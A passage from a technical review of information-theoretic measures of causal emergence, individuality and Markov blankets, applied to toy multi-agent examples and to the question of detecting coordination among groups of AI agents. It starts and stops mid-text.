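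COPYING and PARITY get identical scores, although COPYING has a leader and a follower and PARITY has two agents of equal standing. COPYING loses effectiveness because states converge (00 and 01 both lead to 00), while PARITY loses it because of noise. The score is determinism minus degeneracy, so it can't be used to distinguish these two causes.

Hoel also offers a second version of the new measure, based on sufficiency (how likely a state is to produce its successor) and necessity (how unlikely that successor is without that state). In PARITY, a state produces each of its possible successors half the time, so sufficiency is 0.50. One of the other three states also produces the same successor half the time, so necessity is 0.83. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives 0.33 at the micro level. The macro level scores 1, so the gain is 0.67, compared with 0.33 in COPYING. A researcher would therefore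 call the two groups equally emergent under the first version but rank PARITY well ahead under the second.

Neither version can detect whether the agents interact. In one example, agent 1 never changes its value and agent 2 tosses a coin in every round, each ignoring the other. States 00 and 01 then lead only to each other or themselves, as do 10 and 11. Apart from the state labels, this is PARITY's transition matrix, so any measure calculated from the matrix alone gives both groups the same score. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that such a matrix doesn't uniquely determine a system's elements or mechanisms.

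The opposite error is also possible, where the measure shows no emergence even though the agents depend on each other. If two agents swap values in every round, each depends completely on the other. But each pair of values leads with certainty to a different pair, so their effectiveness is already 1 and merging states cannot raise it. Checking which states the best merger combines helps in some of these cases. For example, if the macro state is just agent 1's value, there is little reason to speak of a collective agent, however high the score.

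### Merging states that behave differently

To set a macro state, an experimenter has to set one of the micro states it contains. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee argued in 2022 that this makes interventions ambiguous in Hoel's theory, because micro states in the same macro state can have different effects.

The problem appears if we change the four-state example so that 10 leads to any of the four pairs, including the locked one, with equal probability. An experimenter can set the group to "unlocked" by choosing 00, 01 or 10. The group can't lock in the next round after 00 or 01, but it locks one time in four after 10. The macro matrix averages these cases and gives a locking probability of one in twelve, which is wrong for all three pairs. Merging them nevertheless raises EI from 0.69 to 0.79 bits.

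*Causal Emergence 2.0* guards against this. Hoel starts a simulated random walk from every state, compares its expected course at the micro and macro levels over five steps, and discards any merger where the two differ. This test would rule out "unlocked" in the altered example but keep it in the original, where all three pairs behave identically.

Jansma and Hoel dropped this check. They report that it made no significant difference to their results, but they don't show the data. They also say that earlier mathematical criticisms, including Eberhardt and Lee's, don't apply to the new theory. But without the check, merging the three pairs in the altered example still raises effectiveness from 0.35 to 0.79, so the objection about ambiguity applies to their version.

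*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) makes restrictions on merging part of the definition of emergence. A coarse-graining must belong to a class that the researcher has declared admissible, do more than rename the states, and improve a property named in advance, such as EI. The paper also notes that the best coarse-graining need not be unique. In PARITY, the four separate pairs and the even-or-odd grouping tie at 1 bit.

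Hoel argues that consistency with the micro level isn't enough, because a macro description can be perfectly accurate and still add nothing. For example, the even-or-odd grouping of STEADY is always right about the next sum, but the separate pairs were already fully effective.

### Agreement among measures of causation

*Consilience in Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2025) tests whether causal emergence is peculiar to EI by looking for it in over a dozen other measures of causation, including ones derived from the work of the philosopher David Lewis, the psychologist Patricia Cheng and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model system has eight states in two groups of four. It always switches groups at each step, but which state it enters within the next group can be noisy. Comolatti and Hoel varied the noise and the convergence among the eight states and compared the strength of causation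 before and after merging each group into a single state.

Every measure showed causal emergence under some conditions, and effective information (EI) was the most conservative. In the many cases where the micro level had no uncertainty, the macro description was causally weaker.

This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on EI's formula. It is weaker as independent confirmation, because Comolatti and Hoel show that nearly all of these measures combine sufficiency and necessity, or determinism and degeneracy. Some are identical. Under common assumptions, for example, Pearl's three measures match earlier ones by Ellery Eells, Lewis and Cheng. If merging states increases both components, measures built from them will tend to rise together.

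The philosopher Joe Dewhurst has questioned whether the gain is causal at all. As Comolatti and Hoel describe it, his worry is that EI captures merely "explanatory" causation. In the four-state example, "it was locked" explains why the group stayed at 11 better than a list of what each agent showed, but only the agents' values caused it to stay there. Agreement among a dozen measures doesn't settle this, because a critic can raise the same objection to each of them. Comolatti and Hoel partly concede the point, writing that it depends on the measure whether stronger macro causation means more causal work, more information or more explanation.

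Someone monitoring a group of AI agents can set aside much of this dispute. A macro state that someone can set, and that reliably determines what the group does next, is useful for control whichever side is right. Whether the group is pursuing a goal cannot be determined from the transition matrix alone, because the matrix does not represent goals.

### Obtaining a transition matrix for AI agents

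The theory assumes a complete transition matrix. Jansma and Hoel analyse only systems whose matrix is known in advance, the largest of which has 40 states. Five agents with two states each have 32 joint states, and six have 64. Ten such agents have 1,024 joint states, so their matrix has more than a million entries.

A language-model agent's state includes all the text it is working from, so a researcher would have to reduce it to a few labels, such as "working", "waiting" and "finished". The supposed micro level would therefore already be a coarse-graining. Ten agents with three labels each would still have 59,049 joint states. The labels must also record everything that affects the next step. If an agent's next move depends on a message it received an hour ago, and the labels don't record that message, a single row of the transition matrix mixes situations with different consequences.

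Recordings alone usually won't provide the right matrix. Jansma and Hoel warn that matrices inferred from observation generally don't encode causal effects, because hidden influences may act on the system. For instance, if a scheduler outside the group tells all the agents when to start and stop, "everyone working" will reliably precede "everyone waiting" whether or not the first state causes the second. Recordings may also miss whole rows of the matrix. A single run of PARITY that starts with an even sum never shows what follows 01 or 10.

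Developers can avoid both problems by restarting their agents from chosen states. A hundred restarts from each joint state of ten two-state agents would take 102,400 runs, which is feasible for small programs but expensive for language models. Many of these states might never occur in practice, such as an agent reviewing code that nobody has written. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, illustrate a similar difficulty with the example of a friend who forgets to water your plant. If every conceivable intervention counts equally, the Queen of England's failure to water it is just as much a cause of its death. They suggest setting only states close to the actual one, such as those that differ from it in one agent's value. This would also reduce the number of runs.

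Finding the best merger is also a problem, because eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways and the number grows faster than exponentially. Jansma and Hoel handle larger systems by repeatedly merging whichever two groups of states give the highest effectiveness, but this method can miss the best scale. In *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) review neural networks that learn a coarse-graining from data by maximising EI. They report that these networks have found macro variables in simulated data and brain recordings. They also note that the rival definition of causal emergence, based on prediction, was designed partly to avoid this search.

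Even with a perfect matrix, the score depends on how much irrelevant detail the researcher's labels record. Suppose each agent also picks a random greeting for its messages, and the greetings affect nothing. Recording them adds noisy states to the micro description and lowers its effectiveness, while a macro description that ignores them stays the same, so the measured emergence rises even though the agents' behavior hasn't changed.

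## Causal emergence measured by prediction

Together, the agents of PARITY carry 1 bit about their joint future that neither carries alone, but merging their states never raises effective information. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) instead defines causal emergence as a macro variable predicting the future in a way that no individual part does, and PARITY meets this definition. An analyst can test for this from recordings, without restarting the agents or knowing their complete transition matrix.

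Rosas and colleagues object that setting every state equally often, as Hoel does, gives weight to transitions that a system may never make. Their alternative uses a weaker sense of "causal", in which a variable counts as a cause if it improves predictions. A hidden scheduler that drives all the agents can therefore produce the same score as influence among them.

### What a macro variable can add

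Let $X_t$ be the values of all the agents at time $t$, and let $V_t$ be a macro variable that an analyst computes from them. $V$ is emergent if it carries unique information about the group's next state:

$$\mathrm{Un}(V_t;\,X_{t+1} \mid X_t) > 0.$$

"Unique" here means that no single agent carries the information, although the agents together always do. In PARITY, whether the sum is even or odd meets this condition.

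Rosas and colleagues prove that a group has an emergent macro variable exactly when its agents have synergy about their joint next state. The amount of synergy equals the maximum unique information that any macro variable can carry, so they call it the group's emergence capacity. An analyst who finds no synergy can rule out emergence without guessing which macro variable to test. Finding synergy is less informative, because the complete list of the agents' values counts as a macro variable in the proof, and there may be no useful shorter summary.

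The result also depends on what counts as a part. If an analyst treats PARITY's two agents as a single part, no emergence remains. Similarly, a planner and the helpers it calls could count as one AI agent or as several.

### The practical criterion and its companions

Calculating unique information requires the joint statistics of all the agents, which are hard to estimate for a large group. Rosas and colleagues therefore offer a practical criterion:

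$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_i I(X_{i,t};V_{t+1}).$$

$\Psi$ is the information the macro variable has about its own future, minus the sum of the information each agent has about that future. Each term involves only two variables, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of agents. For PARITY, with the macro variable being whether the sum is even or odd, $\Psi$ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. For COPYING, with the shared value as the macro variable, $\Psi$ = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit.

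Two companion quantities describe what the macro variable predicts:

$$\Delta = \max_j\Big[I(V_t;X_{j,t+1}) - \sum_i I(X_{i,t};X_{j,t+1})\Big], \qquad \Gamma = \max_j I(V_t;X_{j,t+1}).$$

A positive $\Delta$ is sufficient for downward causation, in which a collective property predicts one agent's future behavior better than any individual agent's value can. Causal decoupling, in which a collective property predicts a collective property, is present if $\Psi$ is positive and $\Gamma$ is zero. The macro variable then predicts its own future but carries no information about any particular agent, and Rosas and colleagues call such a variable "a sort of statistical ghost".

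The table adds a group called REPORTING, in which agent 1 shows whether the last sum was even or odd and agent 2 tosses a coin.

| Group | Macro variable | $\Psi$ | $\Delta$ | $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INDEPENDENT | Even or odd sum | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| COPYING | Shared value | −1 bit | −1 bit | 1 bit |
| PARITY | Even or odd sum | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| STEADY | Even or odd sum | 1 bit | −1 bit | 0 bits |
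| REPORTING | Even or odd sum | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Four-state example | Locked or unlocked | 0.19 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.31 bits |

REPORTING shows that a positive $\Psi$ isn't necessary for emergence. The old sum determines agent 1's next value, which could not be predicted from either agent alone. But the new sum is random, so the macro variable carries no information about its own future.

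The proof that a positive $\Psi$ is sufficient for causal emergence starts from the fact that the agents together carry at least as much information about the next $V$ as the present $V$ does. Subtracting each agent's separate contribution removes everything that any agent carries alone, so any positive remainder must be synergy about the next $V$. The last step assumes that synergy about a summary of the next state can't exceed synergy about the whole state.

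That assumption fails for some definitions of synergy. Under a definition with the identity property, there is no synergy about STEADY's next pair but 1 bit of synergy about whether the next sum will be even. Rosas and colleagues say that $\Psi$ is valid for any decomposition that meets their conditions, and minimum mutual information (MMI) meets them. But someone who rejected MMI because it assigns synergy to agents that never interact can't rely on that guarantee.

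### Positive scores without interaction

STEADY and PARITY have the same $\Psi$ and $\Gamma$, although STEADY's agents ignore each other. Counting the 1s in STEADY also gives a positive $\Psi$, so the result doesn't depend on using the even-or-odd sum, which may look like a contrived macro variable. The count carries 1.5 bits about its next value and each of the two agents carries 0.5, so $\Psi$ is $1.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ bits.

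Averages behave the same way. Suppose ten agents each hold a number that drifts at random, with Gaussian noise and a correlation of 0.9 between one round and the next, and no agent responds to any other. The average carries 1.20 bits about its own next value. Each agent's number carries only 0.06 bits about that value, because it makes up a tenth of the average. The ten agents' contributions add up to 0.61 bits, so $\Psi$ is 1.20 − 0.61 = 0.59 bits.

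This result is mathematically correct, since the average does predict its own future better than the separate agents do. But it means that a positive $\Psi$ can't by itself show that agents coordinate, let alone share a goal. To be evidence of coordination, the score has to be higher than that of agents with the same individual memory and no contact.

### Following information from one round to the next

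Partial information decomposition (PID) shows how agents carry information now, but treats their next state as a single target. It can't distinguish information that ends up in one agent from information that ends up in both. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, fill this gap by classifying the information at both times. With two agents, it can be redundant (Red), unique to agent 1 (Un¹), unique to agent 2 (Un²) or synergistic (Syn) before and after, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 terms. They sort these terms into six modes:

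| Mode | Terms | What happens to the information |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Red→Red, Un¹→Un¹, Un²→Un², Syn→Syn | It stays where it was |
| Copy | Un¹→Red, Un²→Red | One agent had it, and now both do |
| Transfer | Un¹→Un², Un²→Un¹ | It moves from one agent to the other |
| Erasure | Red→Un¹, Red→Un² | Both agents had it, and now one does |
| Downward causation | Syn→Un¹, Syn→Un², Syn→Red | The agents held it jointly, and now it is in individual agents |
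| Upward causation | Un¹→Syn, Un²→Syn, Red→Syn | Individual agents had it, and now they hold it only jointly |

In the first round of COPYING, agent 1's value spreads to both agents, so the whole bit is Un¹→Red. In every later round, it is Red→Red. PARITY's bit is always Syn→Syn, and REPORTING's is Syn→Un¹. Emergence capacity is the sum of the four terms that start with Syn. Syn→Syn measures causal decoupling, and the other three measure downward causation.

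An older measure of integration takes the information a pair of agents carries about its joint future and subtracts the information each agent carries about its own future. Mediano and colleagues show that this measure gives 1 bit for PARITY, for REPORTING, and for a pair in which agent 2 repeats agent 1's last coin toss. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) separates the three cases, because the bit in the last pair is Un¹→Un², information that only agent 1 carries at first and only agent 2 carries afterward.

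Transfer entropy, a common measure of influence, has a similar problem. It measures how much agent 1's present value helps to predict agent 2's next value when agent 2's present value is already known. Mediano and colleagues show that transfer entropy is the sum of four terms, only one of which is pure transfer. In recordings of 40 healthy people watching the film *Fantasia*, transfer entropy was higher from breathing to heart rate than the other way round. Most of this difference came from Syn→Un, and pure transfer didn't differ significantly between the two directions. High transfer entropy between two AI agents therefore isn't enough to show that one is passing information to the other.

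ΦID has 15 equations for its 16 terms, so it also needs a definition of redundancy. Mediano and colleagues mainly use an extension of MMI, which sets Red→Red to the smallest mutual information between either agent's current value and either agent's next value. For STEADY this gives a sensible 0 bits. But solving the other equations with MMI gives 2 bits of Syn→Syn, offset by four terms of −1 bit each, even though the two agents only remember their own values.

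MMI may perform better on real data. Across 1,053 datasets from biological, physical, social and artificial systems, Mediano and colleagues compared a corrected integration score under MMI with the same score under another definition of redundancy. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.95. This supports using MMI to rank systems, but it doesn't show whether a particular positive score means that the parts interact.

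### Why redundancy lowers the score

$\Psi$ subtracts a bit of information once for every agent that carries it. If ten agents all copy one value, the score is 1 − 10 = −9 bits. This penalty can hide synergy elsewhere in the group. Suppose each of ten agents shows two values, one that they all share and one that is random except that the group's sum keeps its parity. A macro variable that records the shared value and the parity carries 2 bits about its own future, and each agent carries 1, so $\Psi$ is 2 − 10 = −8 bits. The group still has the same bit of synergy as PARITY, so a negative score is inconclusive.

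A positive score for a large group may also come from only two of its members. If two of ten agents follow the rule of PARITY and the rest toss coins, the parity of those two gives $\Psi$ = 1 bit. Rosas and colleagues offer a version that subtracts what can be predicted from each pair of agents instead of from each agent alone, which lowers the score to 0 in this case. The data needed usually grows exponentially with the size of the subgroups checked.

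### Tests on simulated particles and flocks

Rosas and colleagues tested the criterion on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Certain patterns of cells, which they call particles, keep their shape and can travel across the grid and collide. The team set up random collisions on a 15-by-15 grid and did 50,000 runs of 1,000 steps each. The macro variable recorded which kinds of particle were present. $\Psi$ was 0.58 and $\Gamma$ was only 0.009, so the kinds of particle at the start predicted the kinds at the end but were almost no help in predicting any one cell.

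They also simulated flocks of ten "boids", artificial birds that steer towards the centre of the flock, away from their nearest neighbour and in the same direction as the boids around them. They varied the strength of avoidance, with 25 runs of 5,000 steps at each setting, and used the flock's centre of mass as the macro variable. The boids circled a slowly moving centre without avoidance and scattered when avoidance was strong. $\Psi$ was positive only at intermediate strengths, where flocks formed and broke up. When the boids scattered, their centre was too unpredictable for $\Psi$ to be positive, and when they circled, each boid alone gave too much information about the centre.

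The preprocessing weakens this result. Before calculating $\Psi$, Rosas and colleagues replaced each boid's position with its distance from the middle of the space, then took the change in that distance from step to step. The flock's centre of mass can't be computed from the ten distances because they leave out direction. But the proof that a positive $\Psi$ is sufficient for causal emergence requires a macro variable that can be computed from the parts. Rosas and colleagues warn that without this condition, any unrelated series that predicts itself will score above zero. Some of the flock's score could therefore come from the discarded directions.

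### Estimators that correct for shared information

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add back the redundancy that $\Psi$ subtracts too often. Information that all $n$ agents share is subtracted $n$ times when once would be enough, so their first correction is

$$\Psi_1 = \Psi + (n-1)\,R_{\mathrm{all}},$$

where $R_{\mathrm{all}}$ is the redundancy among all the agents about the next $V$. In the example with two values per agent, this gives −8 + 9 = 1 bit, which is exactly the synergy. Further corrections add back what smaller subgroups share, at a growing computational cost. Unlike $\Psi$, the corrected score can't be calculated without choosing a definition of redundancy, and Sas and colleagues use MMI.

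They repeated the flocking simulation with 20 runs at each of three settings. They also analysed 10,000 video frames from each of six schools of ten ayu, a Japanese fish, swimming in a shallow tank.

| Group | Movement | $\Psi$ | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boids, avoidance 0 | Tight circling | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Boids, avoidance 0.1 | Loose flocking | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Boids, avoidance 0.2 | Almost random | 0.34 | Barely changed |
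| Ayu | Schooling | −0.01 | 0.98 |

After the correction, the circling boids and the fish, which had appeared to fail, test positive for emergence. Sas and colleagues conclude that high redundancy had hidden it. But the ranking of the flocks changes with the number of corrections. Loose flocking scores highest after the first, and circling scores highest after all of them. The earlier finding that emergence peaks between order and disorder may therefore come from the penalty on redundancy. Sas and colleagues want more settings tested before drawing a strict conclusion. Despite the paper's title, neither test used a group of more than ten members.

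MMI also makes the corrected scores hard to interpret. Under this definition, the fully corrected score is the macro variable's information about its own future minus the best-informed single agent's information about that future. The correction raises the score of the ten drifting agents that ignore each other from 0.59 to 1.14 bits, because it adds back information that MMI treats as shared, although the agents carry different information in equal amounts. The positive score for boids that move almost at random could have the same source. Scores for boids or fish that move independently with the same individual habits would help to settle this.

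### Macro variables that need no help

A macro variable might also deserve attention because someone who follows it can ignore the individual agents. Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth developed this idea in *Dynamical Independence* (2023), and *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* lists it as a third approach to causal emergence beside effective information and PID. A macro variable is dynamically independent if the micro state adds nothing to its prediction of itself. When only the present state matters for the future, the condition is

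$$I(X_t;V_{t+1} \mid V_t) = 0.$$

All the macro variables in the table of $\Psi$ scores meet this condition, including the one for COPYING, which has a negative $\Psi$ because of its redundancy. The one for INDEPENDENT meets it because the micro state can't improve the prediction of a coin toss. An analyst therefore needs to check separately that the macro variable predicts anything at all.

The two criteria disagree in the opposite direction in the altered four-state example, where the pair 10 locks one time in four. If all four pairs are equally common at the start, $\Psi$ is 0.04 bits, so "locked or unlocked" counts as emergent. But knowing which unlocked pair the agents are in improves predictions of locking by 0.11 bits on average, so the variable isn't dynamically independent.

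Rosas, Geiger and colleagues introduced computational closure in *Software in the Natural World* (2024). It compares the distinctions needed for prediction at the micro and macro levels. Histories belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same forecast of the future. A macro variable is computationally closed if the micro-level causal state always determines the macro-level one. Similarly, a programmer can follow software step by step without tracking the voltages in the hardware.

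Dynamical independence always implies computational closure, but the reverse isn't true. The altered example is computationally closed but not dynamically independent. At the micro level it has three causal states: 00 or 01, which can't lock in the next round; 10, which may; and 11, which is already locked. An observer who sees only the macro variable needs just two states, locked and unlocked, because as far as that observer can tell, an unlocked group always has a one-in-twelve chance of locking. Each of the three causal states at the micro level maps to one of these two.

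For AI agents, the three criteria can lead to different verdicts:

- Ten agents repeat the latest instruction of a coordinator that chooses each instruction by looking only at its previous one. The instruction is dynamically independent and computationally closed, but $\Psi$ is negative because every agent carries the same information.
- A team is either "working" or "finished", and its chance of finishing depends on how many files remain. The file count improves the forecast, so "working or finished" isn't dynamically independent. It isn't computationally closed either, if an outsider has to judge progress by how long the team has been working. Two teams with the same files left can have worked for different lengths of time, so the micro state doesn't determine the outsider's forecast. $\Psi$ could still be positive if the files are spread across many agents.

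The coordinator's instruction passes both tests of closure, but it describes one agent that the others obey. None of the three criteria requires the group to respond to anything outside itself. Rosas and colleagues describe a stricter condition by Chang and colleagues, non-trivial informational closure, that does require this. Information from the environment must reach the macro variable's future, but only through the macro variable's present value. STEADY would fail because nothing outside affects it. To apply this condition, an analyst must first decide which agents belong to the group and which belong to its environment.

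## Finding where one agent ends and its environment begins

A score describes the wrong group if the analyst's list of agents omits a member or includes a bystander. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that $n$ variables can be divided into a system and an environment in $2^n - 2$ ways. For ten agents, that is 1,022 divisions. Several methods try to find the right division from data.

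### Information carried from past to future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, define an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its own past into its future. They wanted a test that a visitor to another planet could apply without knowing what kind of life to expect, so their definition doesn't rely on membranes or reproduction. Most worker ants, for example, never reproduce, but their colony persists and adapts.

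Let $X_t$ be the present state of a candidate system, $X_{t+1}$ its next state and $E_t$ the present state of its environment. An analyst can split the information that $X_t$ and $E_t$ together carry about $X_{t+1}$ by counting either the system's share or the environment's share first:

$$I(X_t,E_t;X_{t+1}) = I(X_t;X_{t+1}) + I(E_t;X_{t+1} \mid X_t) = I(E_t;X_{t+1}) + I(X_t;X_{t+1} \mid E_t).$$

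A term with a vertical bar is the information that one variable adds when the variable after the bar is already known. The first split credits the system with everything its own past predicts, and the second credits the environment first. In a 2020 article with the same title, Krakauer and colleagues take three measures from these splits:

- Organismal individuality, $A^* = I(X_t;X_{t+1})$, is what the system's present state tells about its next state.
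- Colonial individuality, $A = I(X_t;X_{t+1} \mid E_t)$, is what the system's present state adds when the environment is known.
- Environmental determination, $nC = I(E_t;X_{t+1} \mid X_t)$, is what the environment adds when the system's present state is known.

Consider a group of trading agents that is either buying or selling, in a market that is either rising or falling. Over many runs, all of these states are equally common.

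| Group's rule | Market | $A^*$ | $A$ | $nC$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep doing the same | Random each round | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Buy after a rise, sell after a fall | Random each round | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Switch after a fall, otherwise keep going | Random each round | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Buy after a rise, sell after a fall | Same direction throughout a run | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

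The group that switches after a fall is the colonial case because all the information about its next move is synergistic. The 2014 preprint instead linked communities of organisms to a high value of $A^* - A$. That difference equals redundancy minus synergy, which is −1 bit for the switching group, so the 2020 definition fits the idea of a colony better.

The second and fourth groups follow the same rule, but the fourth looks like a self-contained organism because the market it obeys never changes. Krakauer and colleagues found the same shift in a simulated pair of units. When they gave the environment a memory, information that had counted as environmental determination became organismal individuality, which they describe as the system adapting to its environment. But from recordings alone, a group that has learned its surroundings can get the same score as one that merely follows them.

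### Enlarging the system step by step

Krakauer and colleagues suggest finding a boundary by moving variables from the environment into the system and checking whether individuality rises and environmental determination falls. In PARITY, $A^*$ rises from 0 bits for one agent to 1 bit for both, so both belong inside. In COPYING, $A^*$ is 1 bit for one agent or both, so the second is unnecessary. But in STEADY, $A^*$ rises from 1 bit to 2 even though the agents ignore each other.

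This happens because $A^*$ and $A$ never fall as the system grows. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that finding a precise boundary therefore requires a penalty on size, but they don't specify one. A simple option is to divide $A^*$ by the number of agents. The score then rises from 0 to 0.5 bits in PARITY, falls from 1 to 0.5 in COPYING and stays at 1 in STEADY, so adding an unrelated agent no longer raises it.

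In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (2025), Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues normalised by group size in this way. They ran 10,000 simulations of evolving species at each of several mutation rates. At mutation rates up to 0.03, groups of five or six species had the highest scores. Above 0.04, single species scored highest, and near 0.05 no stable populations remained. The simulation contained no explicit group-level interactions, so the larger units arose from reproduction and mutation alone. These averages show the typical size of a self-predicting group but don't identify its members, which someone monitoring AI agents would also need to know.

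Units can also be temporary. *Community First Theory* applies a related measure to dividing cells of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. Early on, 97% of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. Once there were eight cells, 27% had become predictable from their own past. Coupling then partly returned before the next division.

### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. With $z$ for the inside, $s$ for the outside and $b$ for the blanket,

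$$p(z,s \mid b) = p(z \mid b)\,p(s \mid b).$$

Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" for networks in which arrows show which variables influence which. A variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The other causes are included because learning an effect can make them informative about the variable. For example, if a display shows only whether two tossed coins match, anyone who sees the display and one coin knows the other.

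Suppose a team of AI agents interacts with the world only through an inbox that outsiders write to and an outbox that the team writes to. The full history of both boxes is a blanket, because once it is known, nothing else about the outside would help predict what the team is doing internally. The boxes' present contents may not be enough, since an agent can remember a message that is no longer in the inbox. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, call the incoming part of such a boundary sensory and the outgoing part active.

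Markov blankets became prominent in the study of agency through the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. According to this principle, anything that persists as a distinct thing has a Markov blanket, and its inside can be described as if it were inferring what lies outside.

### Detecting boundaries that move

Most work on the free energy principle assumes that the Markov blanket is already known and made of fixed components. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) infer blankets from data and let their components change over time. Their algorithm labels every observed element at every moment as inside, boundary or environment. An element must join the boundary before it can pass from inside to environment. A few hidden variables summarise each of the three regions, and the inside and the environment can't influence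 each other directly in the model.

The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the hidden variables, then updates the rules that govern them. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the fit with the best score, which rewards accuracy and penalises complexity. They tried it on four simulations:

- **Newton's cradle.** The most common solution made the moving balls the object and the still balls the environment, with a boundary that appeared briefly at each collision. Another common solution made the still balls the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other.
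- **A burning fuse.** The algorithm followed the flame along the fuse until it went out. Some runs made the burned part of the fuse the object instead, but those fits scored lower.
- **The Lorenz attractor.** This is a single point that moves chaotically between two regions. The algorithm called one region the object, the other the environment and the passage between them the boundary.
- **A simulated cell.** The algorithm found five objects, including a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus.

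An older method with fixed boundaries always chose the middle ball of the cradle, so letting the boundaries move helps. But Beck and Ramstead judge success largely by agreement with human intuition, which is a weak guide for a group of AI agents. The last two results also show that the labels can mark phases of behaviour rather than separate things, so a team of agents that plans and then writes could be labelled as two objects.

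### The most integrated set

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness, has a different rule for choosing a system. For every set of elements, an analyst considers each way of cutting the set into parts and calculates how much the cut changes what the set's present state implies about its past and future. The set's integration is the change made by the cut that changes this least. The set with the highest integration is the main complex, and any set that overlaps it is excluded. In STEADY, a cut between the agents changes nothing, so the pair has no integration. Exact calculation fails for large systems because the number of sets and cuts grows exponentially. Ten elements give 28,501 combinations of a set and a two-way cut, and twenty give about 1.7 billion. The number of joint states also grows. Studies that applied the theory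 to fish schools analysed small groups.

Biehl (2018) points out in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* that the theory was designed for neural networks, which are inside an agent, and that it picks out a single main complex. That is a drawback for multi-agent systems. A company and its employees can all be agents, but they can't all count as agents under a rule that excludes overlapping units.

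### Too many boundaries

Blankets have the opposite problem, because there are far too many of them. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that every microscopic element has one at every moment. They also acknowledge that finding blankets is NP-hard even when the blankets don't move, so no known method is fast in every case. Blankets can also lie inside one another. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa describe a system whose inner part has its own blanket and tracks the states of the part around it. In an AI system, one agent, its team and the network of teams could each have a blanket.

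Krakauer and colleagues allow individuals to be nested, so organelles, cells and bodies can all be individuals to some degree. That is reasonable for biology, but it leaves open whether a team is best described as one agent or several. Beck and Ramstead instead choose the boundaries that give the simplest description of the whole system. This produces an answer, but the answer need not be stable, since the method commonly reaches either of two solutions for the cradle.

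Biehl raises a related problem, which is that a method that finds units separately at each moment can't be used to tell which is which after two collide. Biehl therefore looks for patterns that extend over time, in which every part makes every other part more probable. In STEADY, an agent that shows 0 now is certain to show 0 next, so each agent's history is such a pattern. Neither agent's history makes the other's more probable, so the two are correctly kept separate. However, the calculation is infeasible for large systems without major approximations.

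### Boundaries around things that are not agents

Biehl notes that soap bubbles also satisfy this definition, although they aren't agents. If boundaries can move, a flame can have a Markov blanket, which critics once complained was impossible. But this also means that having a blanket is no evidence of agency.

Beck and Ramstead claim only that good labels help with prediction and compression. They also show that an analyst who knows which parts of a boundary are inputs and which are outputs can use the boundary's history to infer the system's policy, meaning how its actions depend on what it has received. A test of goals can start from that policy. Biehl likewise treats agents as entities that perceive, act and pursue goals, and formalises every part of that description except the goals.

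### Blankets in models and in the world

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that a Markov blanket is a property of a model, but that supporters of the free energy principle often treat it as a physical boundary. They call the modelling tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket".

Critics have questioned a simulation in which Friston found something like a cell membrane in a soup of particles. He first chose the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and only then calculated the Markov blanket around them. He counted electrochemical influences but ignored the mechanical forces also in the simulation. Choosing a different inside or including the mechanical forces could have produced a different membrane.

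Another example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain both influence the same neurons in the spine. If we treat the brain's command as the inside, the hammer is part of the patient's blanket because it is another cause of something the command affects. Adding the tendon to the model, between the hammer and the neurons, would remove the hammer from the blanket, although nothing about the patient has changed.

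Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that the two kinds of blanket are the same mathematical object in different settings. On his view, scientists propose models of boundaries, as they do of anything else, and compare them by how well they account for the evidence. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, argue that scientists can use the principle without confusing a model with reality. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) repeats this defence but grants that this confusion is still possible. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, find the distinction between the two readings helpful.

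Ramstead's reply is adequate for someone who only wants to predict a group's behaviour. But Ramstead also concedes the main point, because a boundary that belongs to a model can change when the analyst records different variables. Bruineberg and colleagues likewise accept that evidence can favour one model over another, but only relative to the data collected.

### A team with a shared memory, tool and orchestrator

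A small example shows how much these choices matter. A shared memory permanently holds one instruction, "agree" or "disagree", which is random from run to run. An orchestrating agent reads it and passes it on. A shared tool, which outsiders also use, returns a random yes or no in every round. Worker 1 reports the tool's last answer. Worker 2 reports the same answer if told to agree and the opposite if told to disagree. After the first few rounds, the scores are:

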